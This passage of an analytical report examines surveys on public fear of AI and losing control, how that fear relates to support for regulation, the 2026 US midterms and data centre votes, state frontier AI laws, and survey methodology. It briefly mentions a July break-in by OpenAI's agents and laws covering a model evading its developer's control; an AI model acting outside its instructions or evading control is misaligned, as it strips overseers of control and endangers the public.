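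The links in the network also don't establish causes. The researchers ruled out some directions of influence in advance, such as a person's opinion of AI affecting their age. But the data can't show whether fear leads people to want a stricter EU regulation or whether hearing that the rules are weak makes them more afraid.

### Choosing between rules in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what kind of AI regulation people prefer, rather than only whether they support it. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 members of online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical proposals. Each person saw nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation,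 whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure the effect of each on people's choices. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one if the rules were written by government instead of companies, and about 3 points more likely if the rules were international instead of national. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, while in China it was small enough to be due to chance.

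People were less divided when they rated each proposal separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Aiming for safety raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.22 points, and even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint. Many people apparently preferred safety but would also have accepted regulation designed to promote innovation.

The researchers could not assign fear at random, so they measured it before showing people the proposals. People who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety by a wider margin than those who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who thought its consequences were unpredictable, compared with those who thought them predictable. Perceived risk made less difference to whether people wanted government or international rules. Worry therefore seems to affect what people want rules to achieve more than who they want to make them.

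Unpredictability is probably the study's closest measure of the fear of losing control, but it is a rough one, because someone could find AI's effect on jobs unpredictable and still be confident that people can switch AI off. The preference for safety was only slightly stronger for warfare (13.7 points) than for the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8), although Lundgren and Tallberg associate military AI in particular with worries about losing human control.

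Before the experiment, people also rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.28 out of 7. After adjustment for other characteristics, those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. But people in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity, so support for regulation did not rise steadily with fear. Some enthusiasts may want regulation because they expect AI to become important, or because they think clear rules would help it spread.

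People with more education or higher incomes were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. But among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these. Well-off people's support for AI regulation may therefore be a poor guide to which rules they want.

### When nearly everyone supports a rule

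In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed down development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but these totals don't show whether people supported the standards because of that concern.

The published totals give only a range for how many fearful people supported the standards. Overall, 73% of adults were concerned and 86% supported standards. At least 81% of concerned adults (59 of the 73 points) must therefore have supported them, even if everyone who was unconcerned or had no opinion did too. If all concerned adults supported standards, so did 48% of the remaining adults (13 of the 27 points).

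At least about half of the people who did not express fear must have supported the standards, so fear can't be what all supporters share. Support could still be considerably higher among fearful people. If, hypothetically, 92% of fearful people and 70% of everyone else supported the standards, total support would be 86%, as in the poll, despite the 22-point gap.

When almost everyone supports a measure, fearful people have little room to support it more than others do, which survey researchers call a ceiling problem. In Quinnipiac's poll, the correlation between fear and support could have been at most 0.66, rather than the usual maximum of 1. The problem is worse for another question in the poll, where 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. At least two-thirds of people who expressed no fear about survival must have said the same.

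Surveys provide useful evidence that many proposals for keeping machines under control are popular, but a rule with support in every group is a poor test of whether fear makes people support it. In Pew's 2017 survey, 87% favoured requiring driverless cars to carry a human who can take over. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. By large margins, voters across parties and age groups also wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control.

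### What people choose when the options differ in cost

People who fear losing control disagree more when a survey makes them choose between policies. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, and 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down. Even if everyone who chose to stop was among the 73% who were concerned about human survival, at least 59% of that concerned group did not choose to stop. Neither did at least a fifth of those who were *very* concerned.

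CBS News likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, surveyed adults a year earlier, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, and the samples differed, but the difference in answer options probably explains more of the gap. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to the earlier survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both that and a pause. If many people would accept a pause but prefer a slowdown, support for a pause will be much lower in a poll where they have to choose between the two.

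A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC illustrates that people can support human control of AI in principle without thinking that AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports interviews with a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These totals imply that at least 16% of the sample, or about 44% of those who did not think AI was developing too fast, still gave human control a high priority.

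Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control, but 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The parties can agree more easily on human control when nobody has said what it would require. A slowdown is more specific, and President Trump had publicly opposed one by the time of the poll.

People also rated each priority separately, without having to choose between them. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about half of adults said that promoting innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. At least 30% must therefore have rated both human control and innovation as high priorities. The poll can't show which they would choose if keeping control meant delaying a useful product.

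Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". But only the minority who are happy with the current pace or want a faster one would see a slowdown as a drawback. People who already think AI is developing too fast would welcome it, which may be why support was so high.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. This is a better test because competition with China is a more obvious drawback of caution and gives voters a reason to go faster. However, the reported wording doesn't include falling behind as a consequence of being careful, and few people would choose to be careless.

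A stronger test would include a specific drawback of the rule. A pollster could tell a randomly chosen group that requiring a safety test would delay new medical tools by a year, or raise the price of AI services by 10%, and mention no drawbacks to the rest. If fearful people still supported the rule when the drawback led others to reject it, that would be much stronger evidence that fear is linked to support for stricter rules than agreement with a general principle is. It would not show how much the issue mattered to them when they voted.

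### Does fear cause the support, or does distrust cause both?

Distrust could make people both fear AI and want it regulated. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Someone who thinks these leaders are reckless has a reason to fear what they build and to want outside rules, even if the machines obey their makers. Gallup (2026) similarly found that only 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly.

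Distrust might explain part of the link between perceived risk and support for slowdowns and bans. In Bullock and colleagues' analysis, perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.60 for slowdowns and 0.64 for bans when it was the only predictor. Adding trust and personal characteristics lowered these to 0.49 and 0.59, so those factors together seem to explain a little under a fifth of the link with slowdowns and less than a tenth of the link with bans.

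This estimate could be too high, because a few short questions can't measure trust very precisely and some of its influence may remain in the coefficient for perceived risk. It could also be too low if fear of AI makes people distrust AI companies, because adjusting for distrust would then remove part of the effect of fear.

The coefficients for trust also shrank when perceived risk entered the model. For trust in AI companies, the coefficient for slowdowns went from −0.27 to −0.14, and the link with opposition to bans disappeared. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how much risk people see. The figures would also fit the reverse order, in which people first judge the risk and then decide whether to trust the companies. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test causation, since everyone answered all the questions in a single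 survey.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Their question was much milder than one about bans, which may explain the difference. People who trust a company might accept ordinary rules for it but oppose a ban on its most advanced products. The study also covered seven countries, and the relationship between trust and support for regulation may differ among them.

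A British experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia comes closer to a causal test. Encouraging people to use ChatGPT lowered both their sense of threat and their support for government limits, which fits the idea that reducing fear reduces support for rules. But a good experience with ChatGPT could have lowered support for a reason other than reduced fear, such as worry that regulation would take away a useful tool.

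A more direct experiment would give a random half of participants a realistic account of AI agents acting outside their instructions, then ask all participants how much they fear losing control and whether they support specific rules. If fear rose but support for a strict rule did not, it would be much less plausible that fear drives support. If both rose, fear would be a more likely cause, although the account might also have raised support by reducing trust in the company that built the agents. Researchers could separate these effects by varying whether the company in the account acted responsibly.

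People who distrust AI companies may not trust the government to regulate them either. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters were not confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% said neither could do a good job.

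Doubts about government don't seem to stop people from wanting rules, but they may affect who people want to write and enforce them. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how very advanced AI develops, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The companies building AI came fourth. Some of the 86% support for "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's poll may therefore depend on the word "independent". A pollster could test this by asking half the respondents about independent standards and half about standards set by the federal government.

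## From stated support to votes and laws

Even people who expect the worst from AI seldom make it a political priority. In a poll that the American magazine *The Argument* ran in early June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, according to Jain, who directs the magazine's political data.

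These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, 5% to 6% put AI in their top two. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on people's priorities.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. Some may also doubt that any politician could prevent extinction.

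### Why a large majority can lose

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A politician who goes against public opinion loses only the votes of people who care enough to switch. Suppose that 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favour a safety rule for AI and 5,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a representative who opposes the rule loses 800 votes. If 30% of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because their jobs depend on AI companies, a representative who supports the rule loses 1,500. Opposing the rule is then safer, even though supporters outnumber opponents 16 to 1.

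The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such a majority often fails to organise. Each supporter would benefit from the rule whether or not they helped pass it, so few have much reason to give time or money. A company that stands to lose millions has an obvious reason to hire lobbyists.

AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the November 2026 midterm elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns, put $79 million into races for 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs the other network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The majority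 who favour safety rules therefore had a well-funded ally, which Olson's theory would not predict.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that money beat public opinion.

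Money can influence laws without deciding elections if it deters other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that one aim of the industry-backed groups was to punish lawmakers who push for state rules on AI. But the threat seems to have weakened during the year. Sledge analysed campaign finance records for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

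### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Polls around the election gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported September results from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported NBC News polls from before the election and from election day. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quoted a post-election result from Cygnal, a Republican firm.

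| Poll, 2026 | What voters or adults said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |
| Navigator, September | AI should be a priority for the president and Congress | 16% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote for Congress | 56% |
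| Cygnal, after the election | AI is what drove my vote | 1% |

The 56% and the 1% can both be right, because voters could name several major factors in the exit poll, while the Cygnal figure counts only those who put AI first. The exit poll question also combined two subjects, so someone who cared only about a proposed data centre near their home could answer yes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The television networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

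Low rankings could still understate the effect on votes. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centres was higher electricity prices, and that the largest group in the October poll named the cost of living their top concern. Someone angry about data centres because of their electricity bill might therefore have chosen the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities.

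Local votes were much clearer. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The side opposing development won all but one, as voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. These places were not a random sample of the country, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if someone plans to build there. But people who had to make a real decision acted on the opinion they gave pollsters. In the NBC exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

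It is harder to find an effect on who won office. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline", although Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican. But many things hurt Republicans in 2026, and Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to attack. Campaigns in difficult districts might also have been more willing to try the message.

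CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted Republican. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but an advantage on an issue does not necessarily win votes.

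Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calculated that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87%) who had lost by the morning after the election were "boosters" of AI on its scorecard. This is evidence that voters punished support for AI only if the share of boosters was lower among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely than other Republicans to lose.

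### Electricity, jobs and control

Votes against data centres are poor evidence that people fear losing control over machines, because most of the reasons people gave were unrelated to that fear. In Boudreau's report, 44% named energy use and higher bills as a concern, 38% scarce water, 29% a less reliable electricity supply, and 24% secrecy and the lack of a say for local residents. The last complaint is about control over planning decisions, and people could equally make it about a quarry or a motorway. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists electricity costs, land use and local control.

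Some objections were about fairness. In Texas, the new Democratic senator, James Talarico, had called for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centres. A research group expects the exemption to cost the state about $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser who said rural counties resented this generosity while schools were closing.

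The Annenberg panel is stronger evidence that opposition to data centres can grow without more fear of AI. Its members' opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in a few months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. Navigator's surveys support this less clearly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% to 58%, but the share with an unfavourable view of AI also rose, from 41% to 51%.

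Unease about AI may still have added to the opposition. At a panel discussion that Mills described, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said there that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Mamo was giving his own impression of what he had heard, and it is closer to the powerlessness that British respondents expressed in the study by Cave and colleagues than to a fear of disobedient machines.

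The share of workers who feared technology would make their job obsolete also rose 7 points in a year, to 27%, according to Saad (2026) in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. A candidate who promised to protect workers could have gained votes from these people without mentioning loss of control over machines.

The midterms gave voters few chances to act on control fear itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the election that over half of voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but none of the 41 local measures was on that question. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress differed clearly on data centres but had similar average positions on AI safety and regulation, so a voter who cared only about safety had little reason to prefer either party. The parties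 were also close in public opinion on handling AI, with Republicans slightly ahead in the New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*) and the two almost level in the AP-NORC poll.

### How fast an issue can become important

Data centres also show how quickly an issue can become important to the public. Reason describes them as practically a non-issue as late as 2025. By September 2026, the share of Americans strongly opposed to one in their community had risen from 17% to 36% in nine months, and the share who wanted AI to be a national priority had risen from 7% to 16%. Candidates who wanted to lead on the issue soon found that their rivals agreed with them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a halt to data centre permits six weeks before he lost his seat.

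Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI as important to voters as abortion.

The comparison is limited because, when the Court overturned *Roe*, both sides had been organising for decades and the parties had taken opposite positions, so angry voters knew whom to vote against. The parties have not yet divided in this way over the fear of losing control over machines. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was a small test of what a crisis might do, and AI was still far behind the cost of living (60%) and jobs (44%) in September's list of priorities. But the break-in had no obvious victims among ordinary voters, and an incident that cut off a city's electricity might have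 a very different effect.

### Did opinion produce the laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI systems, but Congress has not. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the proposals in Congress.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
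|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar rules, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
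| Three proposals in Congress | Not passed | A federal regulator, safety evaluations and power to block dangerous models |

SB 53 directly addresses the fear of losing control, because the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for include a model evading the control of its developer or user. But the state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none requires them to slow down, although 77% of Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll wanted them to slow down or stop. The Illinois audits come closest to the independent safety standards that 86% supported.

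The timing gives little sign that rising fear produced these laws. Worry about extinction in YouGov's series was almost the same in April 2023, when no state had such a law, as in April 2026, when two did. Pew's measure of general concern has also been level since summer 2023. Legislation takes time, so the laws could be a delayed response to the fear of 2023, but opinion alone can't explain why three states acted and others did not. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, yet all three states had Democratic governors and legislatures. Party control seems to have mattered more than differences in public fear.

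California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Its supporters publicised polls showing majority support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report informed SB 53. In New York, the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating the maximum down to $1 million. Legislators and campaigners quoted polls, but this did not prevent the veto in California or the weaker penalties in New York.

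Polls can change how legislators vote, at least on some subjects. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. No comparable experiment on AI legislation appears to exist, and national polls may have less influence than results from a legislator's own district.

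Abbott's halt to permits is the more suggestive case from 2026. Mamo saw Abbott's shift, and a similar one by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, as a sign of growing public resistance, but acknowledged that he had not seen their internal polling. Both governors could also have learned of the opposition from protests and local officials.

A popular law can pass even when few voters treat the issue as a priority, as the three state laws show. In the Cygnal survey in which AI ranked last among reasons for voting, people also named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Legislators can therefore expect little punishment from voters whether they regulate AI or do nothing.

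### Nuclear power and modified food

Public fear has sometimes changed technology policy much more forcefully. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start a finished nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, and their parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, but after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 it shut the oldest ones within days and soon passed a law to close the rest by 2022. The German Greens, which had campaigned against nuclear power for three decades, won control of a state government in the same month as the disaster.

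An accident helped turn opposition to nuclear power into law in Germany, but accidents were neither necessary nor sufficient elsewhere. Austria voted against nuclear power before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the first accident to receive worldwide attention. France went on building reactors after the far worse disaster at Chernobyl in 1986. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after Three Mile Island, but orders had already collapsed because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. Economics and fear both discouraged new reactors, so it is difficult to say how much effect fear had by itself.

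Local siting gave opponents of nuclear power a way to block a plant without persuading Congress. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County in New York refused to take part in one for the Shoreham plant, and the state governor sided with the county. The plant was eventually finished but never entered commercial operation.

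Genetically modified food shows how much influence consumers can have. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products in the late 1990s, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Modified food had caused no disaster, though the scandal over mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators. Even mildly worried shoppers could avoid modified food, because ordinary food was on the next shelf at about the same price, and supermarkets had little to lose by removing the modified ingredients.

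In the United States, polls repeatedly found that large majorities wanted labels on genetically modified food. In 2012, Californians voted on a proposal to require them, which had a clear lead in early polls. Food and biotechnology companies helped fund an opposition campaign that spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters spent. Support weakened after opponents told voters that labels would raise food prices, and the proposal lost with 48.6% of the vote. The same could happen to support for AI safety rules, which pollsters have seldom tested against a specific cost.

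AI shares only some of these conditions. It has not yet had an accident that the public remembers the way it remembers Chernobyl. People can avoid a chatbot, but they often can't tell when an employer or a bank uses AI. Refusing to use AI also would not protect anyone from a system that escapes human control. A boycott looks unlikely anyway, since Boudreau reports that 55% of Americans use AI tools at least once a week.

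The siting of data centres is the closest parallel. A town that bans a data centre doesn't keep AI out of its residents' lives, because a model can serve people anywhere, and the developer may build elsewhere. But enough local and state restrictions could slow the whole industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. Voters worried about their electricity bills could then delay the most powerful AI systems more than any current safety law does, even though few of them voted with that aim.

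## How well these surveys inform the governance of AI

A government or company might use surveys on AI to learn what people value, forecast what they will accept, claim public backing, choose between policies or judge how dangerous the technology is. A question that is useful for one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, asking people whether powerful AI systems should have an off switch can reveal their values, but not which kind of switch would work or how likely anyone is to need it.

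### What researchers ask and what they leave out

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the broadest review of these surveys. It draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Its statistics cover the 189 studies of public opinion.

Most of the questions (88%) were about what people know or believe. Another 7% were about behaviour and 4% about emotions, so researchers seldom measured fear as a feeling. Only 11% offered a "don't know" option. Of the 112 studies the review classified by sampling method, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online without trying to match the population. About three-quarters of the questions went only to people in richer regions, mainly North America and Europe. Academic publications make up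 92% of the studies, so these figures may not describe commercial polls. The database also ends before most of the polls on advanced AI.

Dreksler and colleagues call for long-running surveys that put the same questions to representative samples. They knew of no such tracker in the United States, which slightly undersells Pew's yearly question, though that question covers only general concern. Germany had a much better tracker from 2020 to 2024, with about a thousand people interviewed each month. Dreksler and colleagues also ask researchers to use sets of questions that have been tested to check that they give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to. Several already exist, including a scale of threats from AI, but their practical value is still unclear. The reviewers found current polls "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about AI's risks.

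### Learning what people value

Surveys are best suited to learning what people's priorities are, because people are the authorities on their own priorities. Open questions and questions that limit how many things a person can choose both work well. Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 to describe the risks and benefits of AI in their own words. Anthropic (2026) asked people to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases, compared with 36% who chose helping people with disabilities.

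In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), 59% of Americans wanted much more regulation of AI, compared with 44% for cryptocurrency and 40% for firearms, so the demand for AI rules reflects more than general support for regulation. But people may also fear the regulation itself. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from the free-speech group FIRE, reports that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 72% about government regulation of it, so at least 44% were concerned about both.

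Pollsters have asked which decisions humans should keep making in parole, hiring and lending. They have asked much less about which powers people would refuse to give a highly capable AI system, and what people would give up to keep those powers.

### Forecasting acceptance or backlash

The questions most useful for forecasting are about something specific that people will soon have to accept or refuse. For example, opposition to data centres in people's own areas rose in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel months before the November votes.

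Broader attitudes are less reliable guides to behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and others in which people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications themselves than to support policies allowing them. Anthropic found that nearly half of Americans wanted no AI involved in their own work, even for the tasks they thought AI did best. A company that asked people only whether AI was good at research would have overestimated how many wanted to use it for that work.

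No comparable question seems to exist for the fear of losing control over machines. A pollster could ask whether people would stop using a company's products if one of its systems escaped human control, but people are poor at predicting their reactions to events they have never experienced. A better test would repeat the question after a real incident and check the answers against cancelled subscriptions.

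### Who pays for the claim of public backing

To claim democratic backing for a law, a government needs a poll in which people are asked about that law, told the main objection to it and allowed to answer "not sure". Few polls meet this standard, and many of the organisations that ask about AI rules also campaign for or against them. The dispute over state laws shows the difference this makes.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, favours a single national policy on AI. So does a wider industry campaign, which has a multimillion-dollar advertising budget according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% of voters preferred a single national policy to 50 separate state policies. When asked again after 12 more questions, only one of which included an argument for state laws, 75% preferred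 the national policy.

The arguments moved the result by only 4 points, but voters had already heard some of them before their first choice. The bigger problem is that neither question had a "not sure" option.

| Poll | Choices | Results |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy, or 50 state policies | 75%, 25% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Federal government takes the lead, or states do | 52%, 15% (33% unsure) |
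| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No state rules, state rules until Congress acts, or states set their own | 16%, 50%, 20% (14% unsure) |

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, emphasised that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, but its results are close to TechNet's. If we exclude people who were unsure and count those who wanted state rules only until Congress acts as favouring national policy, 77% favoured national policy in the AI Policy Institute's poll and 78% in Annenberg's. Each sponsor published a defensible figure but emphasised the results it preferred.

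The campaign group Demand Progress opposes a ban on state AI laws. Its *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reports that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight such a ban. Someone can hold this view and still prefer a national policy, if they don't want states to lose their powers before Congress has passed anything.

TechNet also changed the meaning of one result in its summary. In the poll, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the necessary expertise and should not set national security standards for AI. TechNet left out the word "national", which turned a fairly obvious statement into an argument against state safety rules. The poll had no question about whether AI itself might be dangerous or hard to control.

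Groups that want stricter rules do ask about control, but often in ways that make agreement easy. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of its June poll. Support for proposals presented with arguments on both sides ranged from 55% to 71%. Three statements about control were presented without opposing arguments, and 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with them. One of these statements said both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, so respondents who accepted only one of those claims had no good answer. Some of the gap is probably due to the proposals themselves, since an off switch is easier to like than a government review.

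An earlier poll by the same group offered an even more lopsided choice. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists over moving "as fast as possible". In 2023 the group had found that 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down. But that year 49% of AIMS respondents called the pace of development too fast, 30% called it fine and 19% were uncertain, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

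The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is also hard to interpret. Before the questions on superhuman AI, respondents read a description that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said that many researchers thought such systems could follow human-level ones within months or even weeks. Then 66% said the possibility of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it. The other five risks scored between 61% and 66%, so the question hardly distinguished between the six. And 23% called human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI, many of them probably because they misread the negative wording.

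Anthropic's survey is far larger, with 51,993 people aged 16 and over from YouGov's opt-in panel in late 2025. The sample is large enough to estimate opinion in individual states, but its size doesn't correct for any differences between people who join the panel and people who don't. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated their worry about each. Only three harms worried a majority: job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). Each of the others worried between a quarter and a half of respondents, and Anthropic reports that AI "going rogue" worried fewer people than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism.

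A few months later, YouGov found that 80% of respondents on the same panel were concerned about a decline in human oversight. The two surveys asked about different harms, but the earlier one also used a checklist, where people can easily skip an item, whereas YouGov asked them to rate each one.

Anthropic published some results that were unflattering to its industry, including that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. It also linked the survey to its policy proposals, such as mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous systems. Respondents' most popular way to make AI benefit humanity was to hold companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. Anthropic did not include liability among the proposals it listed alongside the results.

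### Informing people before they answer

Surveys can test whether support is more than a quick reaction by explaining a proposal and presenting the case against it. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports such a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland. Respondents read briefings and rated arguments for and against each proposal before giving their opinion. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material.

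Some of the proposals covered AI that makes important decisions about people, such as in hiring and healthcare. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating it convincing, and 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Afterwards, 79% supported requiring these programs to pass a government test before use. This is better evidence of public support than agreement with a one-sided statement, because most supporters had at least seen the objections.

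The survey also covered a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control, and one argument for it was that such weapons might get out of control. Support was 74%, down from 81% when the Program for Public Consultation asked in March 2024. If the earlier sample was as large, the margin of error for the change is about 3 points before weighting, so the drop is probably real. Support for the other proposals changed by 4 points or less.

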